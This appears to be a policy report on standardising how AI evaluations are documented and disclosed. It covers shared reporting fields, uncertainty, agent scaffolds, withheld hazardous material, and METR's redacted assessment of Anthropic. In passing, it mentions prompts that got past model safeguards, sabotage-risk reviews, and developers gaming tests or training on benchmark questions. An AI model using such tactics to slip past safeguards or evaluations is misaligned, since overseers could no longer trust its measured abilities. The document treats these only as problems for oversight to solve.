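Evidence from medicine is a better guide to the dispute over reporting templates than anything either side has produced from AI. It offers some support for templates, since reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed one. A similar improvement in AI evaluation would be worthwhile, because many more reports would include the sampling temperature, the number of runs and a margin of error.

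It also supports what Carro and colleagues say about changes of plan, since a form that authors completed afterwards missed a great deal about them. Their stronger claim, that forms make questionable work look sound, remains untested. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by giving auditors the same flawed evaluation with and without a completed factsheet and asking how much they trusted the result.

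Reuel and colleagues are probably right that a public card can't hold the whole history of an evaluation. But until the linked records exist, most readers won't learn about the process unless the card describes it. A few process questions on the form would be a reasonable stopgap. The virology laboratory could state in a few lines how many sets of questions it ran, how many prompts it tried and what it changed after seeing scores. Readers couldn't verify the answers without earlier records, but an evaluator who wanted to hide something would have to lie about it instead of leaving it out.

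The experience with *PLOS ONE* also suggests that someone has to read the completed forms and send back the inadequate ones. Journals can do this before publication, though they often don't. Most AI developers publish their own model reports, so no journal editor checks them first. An auditor or a regulator such as the EU's AI Office could do so instead, and a template like STREAM would make this easier because it lets outsiders grade a report question by question.

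## What would a common reporting vocabulary need?

A common reporting vocabulary would need agreed meanings for a few disputed words, stable names for models and tests, and a short list of fields that all evaluators fill in the same way. It would also need a place to record an evaluation's history, which existing formats mostly lack. Each requirement addresses a mistake that readers have made or could easily make.

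### What counts as an audit

If a law requires developers to have their models audited every year, what they must do depends on whose definition of "audit" applies.

Staufer and colleagues use "audit" for formalised evaluations of AI models. They count developers' own model cards among the audit reports they studied, so a company could apparently audit itself. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be independent and to use non-public information. All but the most basic of their four assurance levels also include staff interviews.

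Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" more narrowly, to mean examining an AI system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find out what is wrong with it. They use "assurance" for work that also examines the process behind those outcomes, continues throughout development and aims to improve the system. They borrow the distinction from business accounting and acknowledge that other researchers call much of this work auditing.

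| Work | Staufer and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer benchmarks its own model and publishes the scores | Probably an audit | Not an audit | Possibly an internal audit |
| An outsider tests the finished model against set criteria | Audit | Audit, if it uses non-public information | Audit |
| An outsider interviews staff about how the company builds and tests its models | Unclear | Part of an audit | Assurance |

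"Assurance" is ambiguous too. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean how confident people can be in an audit's conclusions, while Kim and colleagues use it to mean an activity that includes audits.

These groups are unlikely to settle on one definition soon, although NIST's request for comments may help with some related terms. A record can avoid the problem by listing what the evaluators examined, who they were, when they did the work, and which criteria they used. A law could require those things directly instead of relying on the word "audit".

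### Stable names for tests

The claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" is hard to check because several tests have that name or a similar one. Reuel and colleagues give every score in Evaluation Cards a path with up to five levels, which for this score are:

| Level | What it identifies | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
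| Benchmark | A particular dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full path prevents someone from comparing this score with one from a different set of MATH problems, but it does not identify the run. Elsewhere in the paper, Reuel and colleagues report a GPT-5 score of 98.9% on MATH-500, also from Artificial Analysis, and don't explain the difference. One figure may cover only part of the benchmark, or the two may come from different reasoning settings. A reader needs the settings as well as the path to find out.

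Paths also help separate individual scores from averages. One record from HELM, a testing framework developed at Stanford, contains five benchmark scores for GPT-4o and a "mean score" of 0.634. Someone who averages all six numbers counts every benchmark twice. Evaluation Cards labels the mean as a summary, but Every Eval Ever, the format that supplies its data, has no such label. One user complained in a review of the format that their software had to guess which scores were averages.

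### Stable names for models and questions

A model that appears under several names is easy to miscount. In the Every Eval Ever data, Batzner and colleagues list 610 results for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". These are listed as the seventh and eighth most-tested models, but would rank second if combined, just ahead of GPT-4.

But merging names can hide differences between models. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 without changing the name, so a merged entry probably mixes results from two models. For GPT-4o, Reuel and colleagues file "openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20" under the general name, but keep the date as a separate field and preserve the original text, so readers can look up GPT-4o in general or that version only.

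Their software first looks for an exact match, then ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, then removes a few known endings. If it finds no match, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to check. In hand-checked samples of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, compared with the 77.4% for benchmarks mentioned earlier. If the errors were independent, all three names in a result would be right about 66% of the time (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The actual rate may be higher, because common names are probably easier to match and appear in more results. Evaluators could avoid most of this guesswork by using a standard identifier when they first publish a score.

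Individual questions need stable identifiers too. In the re-run by Batzner and colleagues that drew different examples from the official run, both sets had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but none of the questions were the same, so matching them by number would have compared answers to different questions. A newer version of a data-processing library had reordered the rows before the software drew its sample. The team noticed because their format also identifies each question by a hash, a code calculated from the text of the question and its correct answer.

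### Fields that prevent particular mistakes

With the names settled, a record needs fields for the choices that affect how someone should read the score.

| Field | What to record | Mistake it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | What the test is meant to measure, and what it leaves out | Treating a multiple-choice score as evidence that a model can plan an experiment |
| System version | The exact model, who hosted it, and which safeguards were on | Crediting one version with another's score |
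| Settings | Prompt, temperature, length limit and reasoning budget | Mistaking answers that were cut off for wrong answers |
| Elicitation effort | How many prompts and tools the evaluator tried on each model | Comparing a carefully tuned model with an untuned one |
| Attempts allowed | The number per task, and the rule for combining them | Reading a score from three attempts as the success rate of one |
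| Scorer | The rule, model or people that graded the answers, and any checks on them | Trusting an automated judge in a language where it is unreliable |
| Uncertainty | A range, the method behind it and the number of questions | Ranking models by differences that are due to chance |
| Relationship to the developer | Who ran, paid for and published the test | Counting a developer's own score as independent confirmation |
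| Deviations from the plan | What changed, when, why and with what effect | Missing a change in scoring that moved the result across a safety limit |

The host is easy to overlook, but a difference in hosts seems to explain the empty Pythia answers described earlier. The official run and the re-run both used HELM's recipe, with a temperature of 0 and a limit of 20 tokens, but the official run appears to have used a hosting company, while Batzner and colleagues used their own system. Every official answer began with a line break, which was also the stop signal, so the software trimmed each answer to nothing. A report that listed only the temperature and length limit would have made the two runs look identical. About 98% of results in the Every Eval Ever data don't identify the host.

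### How uncertain is 83 out of 100?

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network (a shorter name for the International Network), includes a useful example of uncertainty from Canada's institute. A model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89. That is roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better.

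The record should also name the method used to calculate the interval. The simplest method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, gives 76 to 90. The institute's figures match the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. The difference is small here, but it could matter if a safety limit were 75%.

Two models may differ in ability even if their intervals overlap. Suppose a third model scores 90, with an interval of 83 to 94, which overlaps with the first model's. Suppose also that it correctly answered every question the first model did, plus seven more. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all seven differences would favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%, so the evidence that they differ is stronger than the overlap suggests. This calculation requires the result for each question, so a record should include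 those results or link to them.

### Who ran the test, and who paid?

Every Eval Ever has a field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer, but contributors have not settled what it means. Batzner and colleagues describe three options: first party, third party, and "self", for people submitting their own results. Reuel and colleagues' field list for the same format has "collaborative" and "other" instead of "self".

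The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* of July 2026 lists the definition of "third party" as an open issue. Part of the difficulty is LLM Stats, a website that collects scores from other sources. If it republishes a developer's own score and the record is labelled "third party", readers will think someone has independently confirmed the result. One contributor has proposed basing the label on who produced the score, while still naming LLM Stats as the place where the score was found.

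That would fix the republished scores but would still hide who paid, as with the virology laboratory in the previous section. A clearer format would record separately who ran the test, who paid for it, who published the result and who made the benchmark. Most evaluators could fill in all four in under a minute.

### What agents add

A record of an agent test also needs to list the tools, the harness and scaffold, and the limits on time and cost. Batzner and colleagues illustrate why with results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

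| Model | With the Claude Code scaffold | With the CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8%, at a total cost of $87 | 42.2%, at $169 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2%, at $332 | 51.1%, at $412 |

Opus 4.5 scores far higher than Opus 4.1 with Claude Code but slightly lower with CORE-Agent. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, so the gap with CORE-Agent is only four tasks and could easily be luck. Changing the scaffold shifts Opus 4.5's result by 16 tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance. Someone who saw only that Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% would badly underestimate the model.

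Time and cost can differ even when scores are identical. On another benchmark, CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds. The average task took 378 seconds and cost $0.70 with Codex, compared with 502 seconds and $1.00 with OpenClaw. Those figures would be useful to a company choosing an agent or a regulator estimating what an attack might cost.

Evaluators should record both the spending limit and the amount spent, so that readers can tell whether the limit may have held the agent back. They should record tokens as well as dollars, since prices change.

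### How Every Eval Ever stores results

Every Eval Ever is the most developed attempt at such a vocabulary. It stores each run as a JSON document, a text file of named fields that people and software can read. The fields record the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers, including an agent's tool calls.

Few evaluators will retype their results, so Every Eval Ever provides converters for three widely used frameworks. The UK institute's Inspect keeps most of the information in one log. HELM spreads it across at least four files, which the converter has to combine. lm-eval-harness records whether a higher score is better, while Every Eval Ever records whether a lower score is better, so the converter reverses that setting. The direction matters because a score of 0.31 is good if it measures how often a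 model is toxic, but poor if it measures how often its code works.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. LLaMA 65B had two MMLU scores about 15 points apart. Every Eval Ever records both scores and the harness used for each, so readers can immediately see the likely cause of the gap, which researchers originally had to investigate.

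When two runs disagree, a record can also show that nothing went wrong. Batzner and colleagues re-ran WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, and about 92% of the individual scores matched the official ones. The test uses a temperature of 1, so some variation is normal, but a reader who didn't know the temperature might have suspected a bug. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, its scores on that question from two independent runs match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.9, that is 82%.

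The database has grown quickly since its launch in February 2026. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* reports about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. Contributors can also send scores to model pages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, although the tool for doing this supports only four benchmarks so far. Hugging Face requires only the dataset, the task and the score, but each score sent this way links back to the full record.

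These numbers reflect how results were collected more than how evaluators report them. About 71% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, so most evaluators probably never filled in a record themselves. Outside the project, Drupal, which makes open-source software for building websites, has a proposal to use the format for its own AI evaluations. OpenEval has a competing format with its own converters. Two formats can coexist if someone maintains a reliable translation between them, but every difference in meaning makes translation harder.

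### A sample record

The drug company's evaluation of the newer model might look like this in Every Eval Ever's format, with some required fields left out for brevity. The names and numbers are fictional.

```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_organization_name": "Example Evaluators",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "model_info": { "id": "example-lab/newer-model" },
  "eval_library": { "name": "example-harness", "version": "1.2" },
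  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "GPQA-Diamond",
    "metric_config": { "metric_id": "accuracy", "lower_is_better": false },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.76,
      "uncertainty": { "standard_error": { "value": 0.06 } }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": { "temperature": 0.5, "max_tokens": 2000 }
    }
  }]
}
```

This is better than many real records. Reuel and colleagues reproduce one from the company Writer, in which Kimi K2 Thinking scores 84.3% on the same benchmark and the section for settings is empty. But even the fuller record looks the same whether the evaluator tried one prompt or 100. The missing history could go in a second block:

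```json
{
  "purpose": "Choose one of two models for a company's chemists",
  "construct": "Answering graduate-level science questions unaided",
  "plan_registered": "no",
  "prompts_tried": { "newer_model": 4, "older_model": 1 },
  "prompts_dropped": [
    { "type": "free-form", "reason": "no letter found in 20% of answers" },
    { "type": "long reasoning", "reason": "answers hit the length limit" },
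    { "type": "worked examples", "reason": "chemists would not type them" }
  ],
  "changes": [{
    "what": "loosened the pattern that finds the answer",
    "when": "after the pilot run",
    "effect_on_score": "not measured"
  }],
  "other_tests_run": "none"
}
```

A reader can now see that the evaluator tuned the prompt only on the newer model, and that nobody knows how much the scoring change mattered. The block takes a few minutes to write if the evaluator kept notes.

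Every Eval Ever would currently reject this as a new top-level section, because it allows only the sections it already defines. An evaluator could put the same information in one of the free-form "additional details" fields. But if one evaluator writes "prompts_tried" and another writes "prompt_variants", software won't treat them as the same thing, so the common vocabulary needs to include the names.

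Blank fields need a common meaning too. If "other_tests_run" is empty, the evaluator may have run no other tests, forgotten the question or decided not to answer. The existing data already has this problem, with the host field blank in about 81% of runs and marked "unknown" in another 18%. Contributors are still debating whether "unknown" is suitable for every field. The lm-eval-harness converter records a question with no numeric score as a wrong answer with a score of zero, which could make a technical fault look like a lack of ability. A better vocabulary would have separate values for "none", "not recorded", "does not apply" and "withheld".

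### One record for two kinds of reader

Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, present the same record in two modes to serve both technical evaluators, who may want every field, and policy advisers, who may have only five minutes. The research mode lists missing settings and shows which differences in set-up accompany a difference in scores. The summary mode, which readers see first, uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also states what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

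Because both versions come from one record, they can't become inconsistent, as a technical report and a separately written press release often do. A policy adviser who doubts the summary can switch modes to see the evidence.

The same approach would work for some process fields. Software could use the numbers in the sample record to produce the sentence "The evaluator tried four prompts on the newer model but only one on the older model, which may favour the newer model." It could not easily determine whether the evaluator had good reasons for dropping the other prompts. Auditors would probably need a third mode that shows changes in date order and highlights those made after the evaluator had seen scores.

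### Who would maintain the vocabulary?

Volunteers currently maintain Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, and both projects have sensible rules. Every Eval Ever never edits an accepted record. If someone finds an error, a corrected record links to the original, so research based on the original can still be checked. If a developer disputes a score, the maintainers mark it as disputed and keep both sides' evidence visible.

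In Evaluation Cards, anyone who wants to change a field's meaning must publish a proposal and allow 21 days for comments before a steering group decides. Maintainers must declare any conflict of interest. The old and new versions run side by side for at least 90 days. Version numbers matter because revising a definition can change the statistics even when reporting practice stays the same, as happened when Evaluation Cards revised its test for undisclosed settings.

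A vocabulary that regulators rely on would need more than volunteers. If Evaluation Cards falls below two active maintainers, the project will be limited to security fixes and corrections until more maintainers join. The July review of Every Eval Ever listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones. The open comments partly reflect healthy interest in a young project, but a company facing a fine would want a firmer definition of "third party".

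One solution would be to divide the work. The International Network or a formal standards body could define the terms that change slowly, such as "attempt", "third party" and "deviation". The open-source projects could maintain the converters and add fields for new kinds of test, because they can do this much faster. Auditors and regulators should have a say in both, because they will have to use the records. The AAIMES Network also expects shared reporting to require coordination between governments, standards bodies and evaluation networks, but doesn't propose who should lead it.

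### Would a standard freeze methods or invite gaming?

The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. If evaluators must all use the same format, they may stop trying better tests that don't fit it, and developers may learn exactly what to do to look good.

A standard for describing evaluations specifies what evaluators record but not how they test. An evaluator who invents a new test can still use the standard to describe the test's purpose, scorer and limits.

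A format for describing tests can influence which tests people run. If every score is reported with the model's temperature setting, evaluators may all choose the same temperature to make their results comparable, even if it suits some models badly. Every Eval Ever only partly supports tests with several agents or human preference judgements, and Evaluation Cards covers only language models. An unusual test may therefore look poorly documented only because the format has no place for it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their format could entrench current ideas about what a complete evaluation contains.

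Every Eval Ever's rules for adding fields make this more likely. A field normally has to appear already in at least one framework or published result, and contributors have to expect that others can report it. These rules keep the format practical, but they favour information that evaluators already publish. Process fields are hard to add because few evaluators report them, and evaluators have little reason to report fields that the format doesn't include.

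A standard for description also offers limited protection against gaming. A developer could count 50 small variations as one prompt, or give "improved reliability" as the reason for every change. The entries would be complete but nearly useless. Precise definitions would help prevent the undercounting, but someone would have to read the record to catch the vague reasons.

These weaknesses are reasons to keep the required part short. The nine fields in the table above, plus the limits for agents, would cover most of the mistakes described here. Evaluators could add anything else in free text, and mark a field as "does not apply" without losing credit for completeness. The maintainers could review the free text every year or so and turn the most common additions into fields, even if no existing framework had them.

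## What can be withheld without making an evaluation unusable?

Evaluators can withhold a good deal, including most of their test questions and the wording of any successful attack, as long as they record how they made and checked this material and someone independent has seen it. An evaluation is much harder to use when the main evidence for its conclusion is hidden, as in METR's recent assessment of Anthropic.

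### Reasons for secrecy

In the AAIMES Network's guidance on sharing information, Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible by default, except about dangerous content, methods of misuse, and test questions that could leak into training data. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and personal data.

| Reason | What evaluators may need to hide | What they can still record |
|---|---|---|
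| Hazardous content | Questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks | How they created and validated the questions, the number and broad topics, invented examples |
| Methods of misuse | Prompts that got past a model's safeguards | How many techniques they tried, how many worked, how long it took |
| Leaks into training data | Most of the test questions | A published sample, and separate scores on the published and hidden parts |
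| Trade secrets | Model weights, training data, research methods | What kinds of evidence the evaluator saw, and whether the conclusion depends on the hidden part |
| Personal data | Customers' conversations, names of experts who took the test | Number of people, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them |

Hazardous content is probably the easiest thing to withhold, because readers can learn a lot about a test without seeing the real questions. An invented question about a harmless microbe, in the same form as the real ones, can show whether the model had to recall a fact or plan an experiment. But the evaluator chooses the example and could pick one that makes the test look more demanding than it is, so someone who has seen the real questions should confirm that the example is typical.

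When evaluators describe methods of misuse, they have to consider what a reader could work out from the description. A report can show how weak the safeguards are by stating that two of five techniques got past them, each within four hours. Naming those two techniques would save attackers time, even if the report withheld the prompts.

Hiding test questions can make a score more informative. Suppose an evaluator splits 200 questions at random, publishes 50 and keeps 150 private. A later model gets 42 of the published questions right (84%) and 105 of the private ones (70%). The standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, so the 14-point gap is unlikely to be luck. The model has probably trained on the published questions, so the private score is the better estimate of its ability.

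Even the private questions may not stay a fair test, because developers can train on similar questions generated from the published ones. Canada's institute therefore thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the problem much, though there is still disagreement about how large. Withholding questions also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them, such as the misnamed file in the Network's hacking tests. Evaluators could partly address this by publishing questions once they stop using them.

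Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to judge, because a company could call a result confidential just because it is embarrassing. Protecting trade secrets also justifies withholding less of the process than one might expect. A competitor might learn something from the wording of a carefully tuned prompt, but very little from knowing that the evaluator tried 12 prompts or changed the scoring rule on a certain date.

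### Three audiences and an independent statement

Layered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same evaluation. Canada's institute describes three audiences:

- **The public** gets enough to understand the result, with as little risk of misuse as possible.
- **Trusted bodies**, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can get more sensitive information under suitable controls.
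- **Developers** may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so they can fix the model.

Developers don't always need more information than trusted bodies do. They need the prompts that got past their safeguards, but they probably shouldn't get the private test questions, because they could train their models on those questions.

The public still needs some reason to believe the details that a report leaves out. Under STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them, and include a statement from that party in the public report. McCaslin and colleagues mark the checklist questions where they expect this to be necessary, but developers can also do it for other questions if they reasonably believe that publishing a detail would be against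 the public interest.

The value of such a statement depends on what the third party checked. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and commented directly on the redactions. It found that Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed both documents might assume it had approved the omissions in both.

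The third party also has to be able to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

### One dangerous-capability test in three versions

Suppose an independent laboratory tests whether a new model could help someone plan dangerous biological work. Twelve specialists write 160 questions, and the model answers 96 correctly, or 60%. The specialists then discard ten questions as ambiguous. The model had answered nine of those ten correctly, so its score falls to 87 out of 150, or 58%. Human experts average 50% on the same questions. The laboratory also tries five techniques for getting past the model's safeguards, and two work.

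| Part of the record | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Described in broad terms | Full scenario | Full scenario |
| Questions | Number, format, broad topics, one invented example | All 160 | A few, under agreement |
| How the specialists wrote and checked them | Their qualifications and the steps they followed | Their review notes as well | Same as the public |
| Score | 58%, the margin of error and the experts' score | The result for each question | Results by topic |
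| Discarded questions | Ten dropped as ambiguous after scoring, which lowered the score from 60% to 58% | The questions, dates and reasons | Same as the public |
| Safeguards | Two of five techniques worked, and how long each took | Prompts and transcripts | Prompts and transcripts |

The public version contains a lot of process documentation, and none of it would help anyone make a weapon. Readers can see that the laboratory discarded questions after scoring, and that this made little difference. They can also see that the model's lead over the experts is about twice the standard error of its score, before allowing for uncertainty in the experts' score.

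Readers can't tell whether the questions test planning or only textbook knowledge. The trusted body might address this with a statement such as "We read all 160 questions. Most require planning, and the ten exclusions were reasonable. We did not re-run the test." Without the last sentence, readers might think that someone had independently confirmed the 58% result.

The laboratory could also publish a hash of the full question file, so anyone who later receives the file can confirm it is the same one. If the developer ran the test itself, it would already have everything, and only the public and the trusted body would need separate versions.

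### What readers can check in METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is a much harder case. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and that METR was not paid but received free use of Anthropic's models.

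According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

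| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks | Benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The abilities of the unreleased models, which have only codenames such as "Model 2" |
| AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% | Staff members' own estimates, from interviews and informal polls | Exactly what is driving the speed-up |
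| No significant bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months | The conclusion, and a warning that METR's view changed several times | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

Readers have the most information about the first conclusion. METR reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gives 1.4. It offers two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can investigate these explanations by testing released models. But as Mowshowitz points out, the released models alone could support the view that, apart from one jump, progress has not sped up. The unreleased models are therefore important to the conclusion, and outsiders can't test them.

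The public evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People often judge their own productivity poorly, and METR found such reports hard to interpret.

METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text). Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

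A third-party statement works less well here than in the biology example because reviewers are more likely to disagree. Specialists who read the same 160 questions would probably agree on whether most of them require planning, but teams that saw Anthropic's internal data might reach quite different conclusions about what is causing the speed-up. METR's team disagreed internally.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too immature for "verifying" and "auditing" to mean much yet, because companies rarely make claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She thinks researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

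METR's access was still useful because it let METR compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report and find that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### Would Anthropic show the report to Parliament?

Anthropic's worry that the redacted details would help rivals is partly about safety. In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish argued that faster rivals would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but a much less convincing one against showing the report to a trusted body.

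A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November, and the company refused on 4 December. In the company's formal reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) cited commercial sensitivity and the same worry about rivals, and described the redactions as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, which makes a serious misreading of the data less likely but doesn't let anyone else check for one.

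The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out sharing it confidentially with a committee doing essential scrutiny. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is in effect asking for the middle layer of layered disclosure. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that a parliamentary committee may lack METR's procedures for handling secrets. A government institute with technical staff might be a better recipient. But the guidance from Canada's institute doesn't specify who counts as a trusted body when the company and the body disagree.

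### What companies and evaluators want

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop leading models, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". It says assessors should judge independently and explain their methods clearly, but companies should give them "only the minimum information necessary" and protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights.

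The Forum accepts that re-running a company's tests often reveals real problems, such as errors in the original set-up or unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. It also gives reasons why outsiders may not be able to repeat a test perfectly:

- The test may reveal dangerous information.
- The test may depend on the company's intellectual property or on systems it can't share securely.
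- Models do not always give the same answer twice.

Assessors more often re-run only the results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This seems a sensible use of limited access, but assessors need a fairly complete list of results to choose from.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 asks for much more, including access for evaluators inside companies equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, full editorial control, and protection from retaliation. Companies could redact findings and evidence only through a time-limited process, and only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also want companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. A second team at Anthropic would have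 been valuable because it could have reported any disagreement with the first.

The two positions are closer on documentation than on access. The Frontier Model Forum wants to standardise how assessors document and report their work so that others can compare it, and the letter calls for openness about methods, access and terms. Both accept that companies can protect intellectual property. Anthropic could argue that even the letter's terms would have allowed most of its redactions, because details of how it speeds up research are plainly valuable to competitors. METR might reply that not all of the redacted details were "critical", a word the letter does not define.

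The industry report dates from August 2025, and some members of the group behind it have since promised more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days.

### What a shared format could settle

A shared format could settle disagreements about how to report an omission. The previous section suggested a separate value for "withheld", but that value is more useful with an explanation. For the two successful attacks in the biology example, the public record might read:

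```json
{
  "successful_attack_prompts": {
    "status": "withheld",
    "reason": "could help attackers",
    "decided_by": "evaluator",
    "seen_by": ["developer", "government institute"],
    "conclusion_depends_on_it": true,
    "review_date": "2027-06-01"
  }
}
```

METR already reports some redactions in prose. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies, says at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It later explains that judging importance was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. If evaluators marked every redaction in the same way, readers could at least see how many there were. Some would still be hard to describe, because in the Anthropic case even a clear description of certain redactions would have revealed sensitive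 information.

A shared documentation format can't determine who has the final say over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after their public promises. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

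Anthropic has since described three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second and third can publish without it, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first. Two equally thorough reports could therefore be published under very different conditions, and a field for publication rights would let readers see which applied.

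Companies can also influence a report without redacting anything. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw from METR's pilot without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. These editorial decisions may have been reasonable, but a field for redactions would not record them.

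Evaluators would have a stronger position if companies could not refuse them. In a separate report in November, Byrne's committee recommended a new UK regulator with legal powers to require independent verification of safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Such a regulator could insist on seeing the evidence itself, but someone would still have to decide how much of it to publish.
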